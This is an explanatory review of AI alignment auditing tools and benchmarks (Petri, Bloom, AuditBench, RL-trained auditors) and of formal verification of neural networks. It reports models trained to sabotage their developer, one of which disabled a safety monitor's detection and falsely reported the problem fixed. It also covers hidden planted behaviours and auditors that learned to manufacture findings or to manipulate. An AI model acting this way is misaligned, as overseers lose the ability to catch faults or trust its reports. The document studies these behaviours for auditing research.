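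Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains how its researchers write seeds. They spend most of their time listing possible behaviours, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. They then draft seeds, try them on a few models, read the transcripts and revise. When seeds were vague, the auditor filled in the missing details unrealistically, which made it easier for targets to notice that they were being tested. Rewriting the seeds reduced how often Claude models said they were being tested, by a median of 21.7%. Adding a filter for unrealistic messages brought the reduction to 47.3%.

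As a side effect of the rewriting, some models scored lower for taking drastic action on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that these models had probably missed the temptation rather than become more restrained, because the new seeds put it later in the conversation and surrounded it with routine material.

The mix of seeds also affects the averages. Suppose a model blackmails someone in half of the scenarios where it has the chance. It will do so in 2.8% of conversations if 10 of 181 seeds offer that chance, and in 11% if 40 do. Anthropic calls the frequency of such seeds "largely arbitrary" and recommends using the scores only to compare models.

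Petri 2.0 had 181 seeds, 70 of them new. Researchers elsewhere inherit those choices of seeds when they start from the same list. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), for example, used a random 50 of the seeds that suited its set-up. The nonprofit Meridian Labs now develops Petri. According to its documentation, *Inspect Petri*, the tool has more than 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions, and it uses all the seeds by default.

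### Bloom: from a behaviour to a rate

Petri's companion tool, Bloom, starts from a named behaviour. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. An agent reads the researcher's description of the behaviour and any example transcripts, and works out what to measure. It then writes scenarios that might bring the behaviour out. An agent runs the conversations, playing the user and simulating any tools. Finally, a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

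| | Petri | Bloom |
|---|---|---|
| A person supplies | A scenario or concern | A description of one behaviour, with optional examples |
| Agents supply | The details and the conversation | The scenarios and the conversations |
| Main result | Transcripts worth reading | How often the behaviour occurs |

Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how common it is. To check Bloom, they instructed models to behave in ten odd ways and compared them with unmodified models. Bloom separated the two in nine cases. The exception was self-promotion, which was about as common in the unmodified model.

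Bloom uses a model to write its scenarios, and the choice of model affects the questions. For a test of political bias, GPT-5 wrote largely neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. The model that runs the conversations also affects the results. One planted behaviour was to become drastically more cheerful as a conversation went on. With most models running the conversation, the altered target scored about six points higher than the normal one, but with GPT-5 the difference was one point, so a researcher who chose GPT-5 could have concluded that the behaviour was barely there.

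A user also has to read the description before interpreting the score. Bloom's published results for "instructed long-horizon sabotage" come from conversations in which the target is instructed to carry out a secret harmful task. Gupta and colleagues state that they wanted to measure ability rather than inclination here. Someone who saw only a chart of sabotage rates could easily mistake it for a ranking of how inclined the models are to sabotage.

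### A blind test of a real audit

Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing among the company's methods. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's process would catch a model working against the company.

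Researchers trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it. When one had to repair a crashing safety monitor, it made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported the problem fixed. The researchers added two benign models and ran Anthropic's internal version of Petri on all five, with about 700 seeds and 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

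Bowman identified all five correctly. The auditing agent's own summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The transcripts contained evidence against the other two, and the judge had nearly always flagged it, but it was lost when the agent combined thousands of results. The benign models also behaved erratically, so the saboteurs' averages didn't stand out. Bowman found the saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those with high scores for bizarre behaviour.

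An average is a poor measure here because a saboteur can behave normally most of the time. One transcript in which a model deliberately disables a safety monitor should count for more than a hundred vaguely odd ones. Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent would have caught all three saboteurs if it had compared them with the production version of Sonnet 4.5, which is better behaved than the benign models in the test. But Bowman knew to look for sabotage, and the saboteurs didn't try to hide it.

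### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, the largest comparison of auditing tools, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. These include flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and writing fake solutions to impossible programming problems. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. These combinations give four models per behaviour, or 56 in all.

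The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it has to submit ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and it succeeds if a language model judges any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each target model in each set-up, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

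Three of the tools change how the agent gets text out of the target. The agent can write the first words of the target's reply, have the target write the user's next message, or give the target raw text to continue outside any conversation. Each tool has a plain version, in which the agent writes every input itself, and an assisted version. In the assisted version, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at once, with an optional hint from the agent, and returns all the results.

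| Extra tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, assisted | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, assisted | 53.2% |
| Starting the target's reply, assisted | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain versions of the same three tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The plain and assisted versions give the same kind of access to the target, but only the assisted ones helped. The agent lacked a large and varied supply of things to try.

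Most of the gain came from the models trained on documents. On these, continuing raw text succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the weaker training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger. That tool suits these models because they learned the behaviour from documents about it. On models that learned from demonstrations, the gains were modest after the weaker training and nearly zero after the stronger. In this last group, the hardest, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chatting alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

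Tools that read or change the model's internals helped mainly on the easiest group, the document-trained models with the weaker training. Five such tools averaged 46.9% there, against 40.2% for chatting alone. On models with the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse. Activation oracles and a form of steering based on confessions were the best of the five, and SAEs gave little benefit overall.

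Some individual cases were much more encouraging. One model criticises proposals to regulate AI, but only when the conversation is about specific legislation. On the easiest version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, in 8 with SAE features, which pointed to AI policy, and in 14 with activation oracles. Another model gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. When this model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked there, which led the agent to compare how it treated people from different companies. With that tool, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the weaker training, though it rarely did so by chatting. In both cases, the tools pointed to a topic that the agent would probably not have raised itself.

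In the headline rates, an agent succeeds if any one of its ten guesses is right, so in practice someone would still have to check all ten. Every model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often an agent would flag a harmless model. An agent may also fail because the planted behaviour is weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check on 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are built on Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen did.

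### How Petri's transcripts misdirected the agent

Access to Petri made the agent worse, which is odd because Petri gave it extra evidence from several hundred conversations. For each target, Sheshadri and colleagues ran 106 of the default seeds from Petri's first version three times each, which produced about 318 transcripts. They kept the 50 that the judge rated most concerning and bizarre. The agent could read summaries of all 50 and open any transcript in full.

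Petri's effect depended on the behaviour. One set of models defers to users who are wrong. The agent found this in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 without it. This is probably because the behaviour shows more clearly over several turns than in a single reply. Another set cares strongly about animal welfare and withholds information from users who might harm animals. The agent found this in 60 of 64 runs by chatting, but in only 37 with Petri.

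Sheshadri and colleagues attribute Petri's limited value here to its default seeds. Most of these give the target an opportunity for high-stakes sabotage, and their writers did not intend them to cover every kind of concerning behaviour. A model with a hidden concern for animals has little occasion to show it in a scenario about stealing company secrets. The selection of transcripts may have further narrowed the range of behaviours found, since behaviour that is neither alarming nor bizarre, such as tasteful flattery, would seldom reach the top 50.

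The narrow set of transcripts hurt the agents' investigations. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them. In half of these runs, the agent used its questions to test ideas from the transcripts, such as whether the target was trying to preserve itself, which agents without Petri almost never raised. The people who wrote the seeds had been interested in sabotage and self-preservation, and through the transcripts their interests became the agent's hypotheses about models that had other faults.

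This result doesn't count against Petri with well-chosen seeds. A user who suspected something about animals could write a seed about a farmer or a pest controller and would probably find the behaviour quickly, but the idea of looking at animals would have come from the user.

### Finding the hypothesis

Sheshadri and colleagues call the general problem a *tool-to-agent gap*, meaning that a tool can produce good evidence that never appears in the agent's answer. They give three causes.

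Agents often don't use the tools they are given, or use them badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the plain version of raw text continuation, the agent never tried it. When agents could write the start of the target's reply, they often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing new.

A noisy tool can also distract an agent from methods that work, as Petri's transcripts and steering towards honesty both did. Steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents spent their time investigating the confessions. On the easiest group of models, honesty steering lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points and Petri by 5.

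Finally, an agent may have the evidence and not see what it means. For the model that fakes solutions to programming problems, the SAE returned features about the input and output formats used in competitive programming. The connection would be obvious to someone who already knew the answer, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested whether the model was writing code that just returned the expected results. In another case, Petri's summaries clearly described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic, but the agents mistook this for sycophancy.

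Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis against the evidence is easy, but generating the right one from many possibilities is hard. Their tool development reflects this difference. To judge whether a tool's output was useful, they gave a language model the output and a description of the true behaviour and asked whether the output pointed to that behaviour, whereas the investigator had to work without the description.

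How far the conclusion generalises is less certain, because it rests mainly on case studies and all the investigations used Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind the best current ones. Sheshadri and colleagues expect stronger agents may need less help to use their tools well. A stronger agent might also have interpreted the growing enthusiasm correctly. Neither improvement would help when a tool produces no evidence because nobody wrote a scenario in which the fault could appear.

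### Training auditors by reinforcement learning

Another way to get better investigators is to train them. Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Haiku 4.5 as an auditor in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behavior that earned high scores more likely. Someone therefore has to decide what a good audit is and how to score it.

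Rosu and Wang began with two simple scores. With the first, the auditor investigated ordinary production models and was rewarded more when its transcript looked more concerning, by a measure taken from Petri. With the second, it investigated a target whose system prompt gave it a hidden behaviour, and the reward was all-or-nothing. Depending on the score, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established. The auditor with the concern score began pressing targets for confessions, and the one with the all-or-nothing score became aggressive and manipulative.

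The concern score failed because it rewarded the auditor for making a model look bad, whether or not anything was wrong with it. An honest report that a target seemed fine would have scored almost nothing. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, which rephrased one explanation 45 times for a slightly higher score, had a similar incentive. An auditor that exaggerates can do more damage, though, because people may delay or retrain a model based on its report.

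The remedy had two parts. A judge compared two investigations of the same target in the same scenario and preferred the better one, instead of scoring each alone. Rosu and Wang also included targets with no planted behaviour, so an investigation could win by reporting that nothing was wrong. These benign targets made up half of each batch in the best version, and they found them necessary to keep false alarms rare.

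| | Trained Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the audit | 72.7 | 68.0 |
| Realism of the conversations | 14.0 | 13.1 |

The trained auditor also scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. It matched Opus 4.6, a much larger model, on the three measures combined, and its skills carried over to AuditBench's harder targets. Rosu and Wang hadn't trained separately for realism. The auditor's realism score still rose from 4.6, but it remained low.

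The auditor's strategy also changed. Rosu and Wang had a language model summarise the strategy in each of 81,000 transcripts, then grouped the summaries. The best auditor no longer pushed for a confession. It ran controlled experiments, varying the framing of a scenario and comparing the target's answers, much like a good human investigator would. This shift came from changing what the auditor was rewarded for.

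### The limit of planted faults

All of these success rates depend on an experimenter who already knows the right question. Without a known fault, nobody could tell that an agent had missed something, or compare tools over hundreds of runs. Planted faults make this possible, but they also make the tests unlike a real audit in several ways.

Researchers who already know a model's fault can use that knowledge to tune their auditing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of their 56 models, choosing settings such as steering strength by how well the output pointed to the planted behaviour. An auditor can't do this with a new model, because its fault is not yet known.

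Planting a fault by training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its activations, which may make the fault easier to find than one that emerged gradually from ordinary training. Anthropic gives a similar warning about the auditing game, where a few documents explained everything wrong with the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that researchers should also check that a model with a planted fault is otherwise as capable as the original. According to its survey, Marks and colleagues reported only how often their model showed the planted behaviour.

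Success on planted faults may therefore not carry over. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that three kinds of interpretability tool that had helped in auditing games did not help an agent predict how naturally occurring behaviours would respond to prompt changes. Agents do sometimes find real faults and oddities. Bricken and colleagues report that their red-teaming agent found behaviours that Anthropic later described in its Claude 4 report. But a list of discoveries can't show what share of a model's faults the agent found.

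The range of planted faults is also narrow. Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on the same ten behaviours that Bricken and colleagues had used, and nine of those ten are among AuditBench's 14. Researchers thought of all these faults before any agent started looking. An agent could learn to find all 14 reliably and still be unable to recognise a kind of fault that nobody has thought of.

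## Verifiers: proving a property someone has to write down

An auditing agent that holds a thousand conversations with a model has evidence only about those conversations. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that the model has no fault on any input in a chosen set, including inputs nobody has tested. To do this, someone must first define in mathematical terms what counts as a fault, in a statement called a property or specification. For many of the faults that worry auditors most, there is no agreed way to write one.

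### What a verdict covers

Seshia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, reduces verification to the question of whether a system satisfies a specification in a given environment. The answer is yes, with a proof if possible, or no, with a counterexample. In one of Seshia's examples, the system is a car that has to brake when an obstacle is near.

For neural networks, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out the question as a search. The verifier takes a network $f$, a condition $\psi_{\text{in}}$ that picks out the inputs to cover, and a condition $\psi_{\text{out}}$ that describes unsafe outputs. It then looks for an input that meets both:

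$$\exists x:\ \psi_{\text{in}}(x) \wedge \psi_{\text{out}}(f(x))$$

If no such input exists, the network passes. For simple enough networks and conditions, a verifier can determine this exactly. But most verifiers save time by calculating a range that is certain to contain the network's outputs. The range may include unsafe outputs that the network never produces, so a failed proof doesn't always mean the network is unsafe.

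A pass covers every input that satisfies $\psi_{\text{in}}$, including ones no tester would think of. It gives no information about other inputs or about bad outputs that $\psi_{\text{out}}$ leaves out.

### Local robustness, the property that is easy to state

Most work on verifying neural networks concerns robustness to small changes in the input. For an image $x_0$ and a distance $\varepsilon$, a classifier is locally robust if

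$$\forall x:\ \|x-x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \arg\max_i f_i(x) = \arg\max_i f_i(x_0)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the network's score for label $i$, and $\|x-x_0\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel. The formula requires the label to stay the same whenever each pixel changes by at most $\varepsilon$.

Suppose the input is a single number $x$, and the network scores "cat" as $2x$ and "dog" as $x+1$. At $x_0=3$ the scores are 6 and 4, so the label is "cat". With $\varepsilon=1$, $x$ runs from 2 to 4, "cat" always scores higher, and the network passes. With $\varepsilon=2.5$, the verifier can return the counterexample $x=0.5$, where "dog" scores 1.5 and "cat" scores 1.

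This property is appealing because nobody has to define a cat. The standard is the network's own answer on $x_0$, and the user supplies only a distance and a number. The same formula works for tumours and traffic signs. But a network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust, and a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can give the same wrong answer on every nearby image. The property is harder to apply to text, because inserting the word "not" is a small edit that should often change the answer.

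Now try "the model does not deceive". One attempt might be

$$\forall x \in X,\ \forall p:\ \neg\big(\text{asserts}(M,x,p) \wedge \text{believes}(M,x,\neg p)\big)$$

In words, the model $M$ never asserts a claim $p$ that it believes to be false, whatever the input $x$. "Asserts" and "believes" have no agreed mathematical definition for a language model, even though the formula looks as tidy as the robustness one. A model that misleads people using only true statements would also satisfy the formula.

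In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the world, so defining harmful advice would need a very detailed world model. They consider forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to extract its beliefs. They expect similar problems with a rule against lying.

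An engineer could get past this by defining "believes" as some SAE feature activating above a threshold. A verifier could then prove something about the feature, but this would not resolve any of the doubts about whether the feature tracks belief.

### Checking an explanation by swapping its parts

An explanation of a model's mechanism may be easier to make precise than a word like "deceive". In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger and colleagues offer a common language for such explanations, to keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories unconnected to the model's internals. The researcher writes the proposed algorithm as a set of variables and matches each one to part of the network's activations. If the algorithm is right, changing a variable should have the same effect as changing the matching activations.

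Mueller and colleagues' search for a "carry" signal in addition was a test of this kind. For name completion, the algorithm might have a single inner variable that records whether the first or the second name repeats. Setting it to "first" for the sentence about Mary and John changes the algorithm's answer from "Mary" to "John". The researcher then patches in the matching activations from a sentence in which the first name repeats, and checks whether the network also answers "John". The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree.

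Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in 2022, also tests changes that should make no difference if an explanation is right. Suppose the explanation is that a head tracks only the order of the names. A researcher can then replace the head's output with the one it produces on any other sentence with the same order, and the model should perform as well as before. If performance drops, the explanation has left something out.

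### When any algorithm fits any network

To use causal abstraction, a researcher also has to decide how a variable may be stored. It could occupy a few neurons, or a direction spread over many neurons, or some more tangled arrangement. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping between activations and variables can be as complicated as the researcher likes. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network perfectly, given five assumptions:

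- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions suggest why the result holds. If the activations identify the input, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input, run the algorithm itself and select activations that produce the algorithm's answer. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the mapping performed.

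Sutter and colleagues also showed that such mappings can be learned. They used four Pythia language models, of which only the two largest had learned name completion. With a flexible mapping, the name-order algorithm matched models of every size with 100% accuracy even when their weights were random. A perfect match under such a mapping therefore can't show that a trained network uses the algorithm.

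Linear mappings behaved much better. Their accuracy rose roughly as the largest model learned the task and came close to 100% only at the end of training. But even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task. Allowing only linear mappings also assumes that the model stores information linearly, and there is good evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear result here but admit they can't justify the preference formally.

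The theorem is less damaging in practice than it suggests, because it guarantees that a perfect mapping exists but not that anyone can learn one that works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested the flexible mapping on names it hadn't seen in training, it failed. A researcher who always tests on new names would therefore have caught this false match. Under the theorem, one explanation fits every network unless the researcher also limits the mapping. This differs from the earlier finding by Méloux and colleagues that one network can support many explanations.

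### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, put explanations to a different use. They trained 151 tiny transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. They then tried to prove that each model's average score is at least some bound $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(l, M(t))\big] \ge b$$

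In this formula, $t$ is an input, $l$ is its correct answer, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs, and $f$ is the score for the model's output $M(t)$. $f$ can be any score that someone can write down. Here it is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The obvious way to prove the model's exact accuracy is to run it on all $64^4$ inputs, about 16.8 million. But each additional number in the input multiplies the cases by 64, so this method is infeasible for a real language model.

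Each model has one attention head, which attends far more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of one in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

These facts shorten the proof. The head mixes the numbers it attends to, so for the input 12, 30, 45, 20, a mixture of 12 and 30 can't interfere with the answer more than the worse of the two does alone. If the model is right on the sequences that contain 45, 20 and only one of the other two numbers, it must also be right on the original. The proof therefore has to check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers, and it can assume the least favourable order for each.

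| Proof | Operations per model | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| At most three distinct numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Full explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Full explanation, cruder bound on errors | about 2 million | 34.9% |
| Full explanation, very crude bound on one component | about 2 million | 0.0003% |

The models' real accuracy is 99.92% in every row. The proven figure falls because a proof has to use the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't cover. The theorem in the last row is true but useless, and Gross and colleagues call such bounds vacuous.

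A proof that assumes the worst case for each part of a network guarantees less than it could when those worst cases can't happen together. Suppose one part contributes 10 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones, and another does the reverse. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes each part's minimum separately can guarantee only 0. Gross and colleagues used a trick that keeps some of the connection between the parts, and it accounts for the difference between 34.9% and 70.2%.

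They had no such trick for small, patternless errors. When they simplified several of the model's weight matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers. If so, compact proofs may never work for large models unless their guarantees are weakened.

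Proofs about a model's performance offer a way to grade explanations without an expert's answer to compare them with. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a program that takes a model's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed level of performance. A more faithful explanation should give a higher guarantee for the same amount of computation. The grader has to consider both the guarantee and the amount of computation, because the proof that uses no explanation gets the best guarantee. Gross and colleagues tested the idea only on one-layer models with no feed-forward blocks, and they acknowledge that the proofs taught them nothing new of substance about those models.

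### Circuits with guarantees

Most tests of a circuit compare it with the full model on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that the two agree throughout a region around each sample:

$$\forall z \in \bigcup_j B_\varepsilon(x_j):\quad \|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta$$

$B_\varepsilon(x_j)$ is the set of inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of the example $x_j$, $f_G$ is the full network, and $f_C$ is the circuit with everything outside it held at fixed values. An ordinary verifier can check this if the network and a copy of the circuit are joined into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier then checks that the gap between the two sets of outputs stays within a limit. A second guarantee fixes the examples and lets the activations outside the circuit take any values they could have on a range of inputs. This addresses the complaint that results depend on which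 values a researcher happened to patch in.

On standard image models, circuits found by sampling-based methods stopped matching the full network after even tiny changes to the input. The new circuits came with proof that they would keep matching it under such changes. The user still chooses the examples, the distance $\varepsilon$ and the tolerance $\delta$.

The user also has to choose what "smallest circuit" means. Hadad and colleagues use a toy network that combines six signals with XOR. The first signal is $x_2$, the second and third are both $x_1$, the fourth and fifth are both $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and the sixth is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the output is $x_2$.

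| Circuit | In what sense it is minimal |
|---|---|
| Signals 1 to 5 | Removing signal 1 breaks it |
| Signals 1, 2 and 3 | Removing any one signal breaks it, but removing 2 and 3 together doesn't |
| Signals 2 and 4 | Removing any signal or group of signals breaks it |
| Signal 1 | No working circuit is smaller |

An algorithm that removes one part at a time, as ACDC does, can stop at the second row and keep two signals that contribute nothing. The last two circuits compute the same output but have no signals in common. A proof that either circuit is faithful would be correct, but it would not show whether the network's behaviour is desirable, because a faithful circuit of a deceptive model is also deceptive.

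### The cost of writing specifications

Engineers who verify hardware and aircraft systems have dealt with this problem for decades. Rozier (2016), in *Specification*, calls specification "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in checking autonomous systems. For one study of automated air traffic control, people spent over 100 hours preparing the inputs to a verifier that ran for less than 10 hours. A larger follow-up took over 1,000 person-hours to prepare 1,620 checks, which ran for about five minutes each on average, or roughly 135 hours in total.

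Those hours went into a formal model of the system as well as its properties, so they overstate the time needed for the properties alone. A neural network's weights already provide the model. But writing the properties is hard even for aerospace engineers, who at least know roughly what an aircraft should do. Rozier reports that some critical systems at NASA never get formal requirements, and that others get them only at the testing stage. Written requirements can mix descriptions of how a system is built, how it should behave and why it complies with the rules, sometimes in one sentence.

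### A pass that means nothing

Even a well-formed property can pass for a useless reason. Suppose a company wants to prove that a monitor raises an alarm whenever a model's deception score $d$ exceeds 0.9:

$$\forall x \in X:\ d(x) > 0.9 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{alarm}(x) = 1$$

The company uses a set of arithmetic prompts as $X$, on which $d$ never rises above 0.7. The verifier searches for a prompt where $d$ exceeds 0.9 and the alarm stays silent. It reports a pass because no prompt in $X$ scores that high. It would also report a pass if the alarm were disconnected, and it would "prove" the opposite property, that the alarm stays silent whenever $d$ exceeds 0.9.

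A vacuity check exposes this by changing part of the property and running the verifier again. If the company replaces $\text{alarm}(x)=1$ with a statement that is always false and the property still passes, the first result did not depend on the alarm. The same check would catch a property that every network passes because no input can meet its conditions, such as one that requires a pixel to be both above 200 and below 100.

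Such passes are common. Beer, Ben-David and colleagues at IBM reported in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997) that typically 20% of properties passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design. In their experience, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the property or the assumptions about the environment. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues later noted in *Vacuity in practice* that other studies had found vacuous passes that users didn't consider a problem. For example, a property could concern an optional function that is switched off in that version of a chip. So when a property passes vacuously, somebody has to look at it again and judge whether the vacuous pass matters.

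Rozier describes three other checks on the specifications. A *satisfiability* check tests whether each property can be true, whether its negation can be true, and whether all the properties can be true together. A *realizability* check tests whether any system could meet the properties whatever its environment does. A *coverage* check identifies system behaviours that no property mentions. Coverage comes closest to catching a question that nobody asked, but it requires a definition of "all the system's behaviours", and researchers have proposed several. For a language model, any list of those behaviours would be enormous.

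### The case for guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues recognize that specification is hard, but they argue that powerful AI systems should come with quantitative guarantees because testing can miss serious faults. OpenAI tested successive versions of ChatGPT at length, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to show what theory can add. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper understanding of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

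The proposal has three parts: a *world model*, which predicts the effects of the AI's outputs; a *safety specification*, which defines acceptable effects; and a *verifier*, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. The world model is needed because people care about outcomes, such as no one getting hurt, that a verifier can't check from the AI's text inputs and outputs alone.

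"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks safety specifications from level 0, where there is no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every situation. At level 3, people write limited properties by hand, such as keeping a drone inside a safe region. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula, but neural networks supply the meaning of some of its concepts. At level 5, AI systems write the parts and people audit all of them.

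In the same paper, Dalrymple and colleagues give as their first reason why advanced AI is dangerous that people find it hard to specify a goal without leaving a gap between what they wrote and what they meant. The main objection to verification is that a proof about a safety specification may only move that gap from the AI's goal to the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a partial answer to the problem of flawed specifications. A safety specification only has to rule out unacceptable outcomes, and a system can satisfy it completely, so there is no pressure to keep optimizing for a flawed target. They also suggest using several specifications at once, or measurable stand-ins for vague concepts such as harm. This is persuasive for robots and medical devices, where engineers already write such specifications. They accept that the task gets harder as systems become more general. More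 general systems are also where people most need help from interpretability and auditing.

Errors in the world model are easier to allow for than errors in the specification. If the world model has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over $n$ steps holds with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon=0.001$ and 1,000 steps, that bound is about 37%, so an engineer can see how weak the guarantee is. If the specification's definition of harm omits some kind of harm, the calculated probability stays the same, so the engineer can't detect the omission from it.

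The idea has gained support as a research goal, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes "guaranteed safety by design". One approach it lists is to turn some of what a network has learned into ordinary code that a verifier can check. It gives the analogy of a physicist who can program a rocket's steering but not the image processing they use to recognise their mother. Deception may well be closer to the second kind of knowledge.

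### Language models that write specifications

Writing proofs used to take much of the effort in verification, and AI is rapidly reducing that effort. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic used an internal model to translate Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The translation is 13 million lines long and took 11 days, though mathematicians had expected it to take several years. Nobody had to work out what Anthropic should prove, because the theorem already had a one-line statement: no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2.

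Models are also getting better at writing the statement to be proved. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 581 programming problems in English and asked for formal specifications of valid inputs and correct outputs. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8%, other leading models on 51.1% to 57.8%, and open-source models on 21.5% to 25.5%. Agents often failed on problems for which they could write a correct program.

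A simple problem shows what can go wrong. The task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or to return −1 if the number isn't there.

| Faulty specification | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Every number in the list must be larger than the last | It excludes the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 |
| The list only has to have the stated length | It allows the unsorted list 3, 2, 3 |
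| The output must be the position of a match | It rejects −1 when the number is missing |
| Any matching position will do | It accepts position 3 for the number 20, though the first is at position 1 |

With the last specification, a verifier could certify a program that gives wrong answers. With the first, a program that passes could be correct on every list the proof covers, but the proof wouldn't cover lists with repeated numbers. If an agent wrote an input condition that no list satisfies, every program would pass because there would be no inputs to check.

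Agarwal and colleagues found these errors by running the specifications on test cases. Some of the test cases were "hacks", inputs that human competitors had designed to break one another's programs, and these revealed faults that the official tests missed. A language model judge missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught, so having one model read another's specification isn't a sufficient check.

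Different ways of scoring specifications give different results. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Code wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark called CLEVER. CLEVER's own scoring, which requires a proof that the new specification is equivalent to a reference one, accepted only 81.3%. The gap could mean that the reference is too narrow or that "arguably valid" is too generous. Experts can't always settle such disputes because they overlook subtle errors too, as *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out.

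Testing specifications against programs avoids the need for a reference specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) presents a benchmark of 1,403 programs, with up to one correct and two incorrect solutions for each problem. A good specification should accept the correct solution and reject the incorrect ones. *Spec-Harness* (2026) scores a specification's correctness and completeness separately, for both inputs and outputs, so that each fault suggests a repair.

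All of these benchmarks start from a person's requirements or from solutions already marked right or wrong. An agent could write a hundred formal definitions of deception, but researchers would have no comparable way to choose among them, because they have no set of marked cases that covers every kind of deception they care about.

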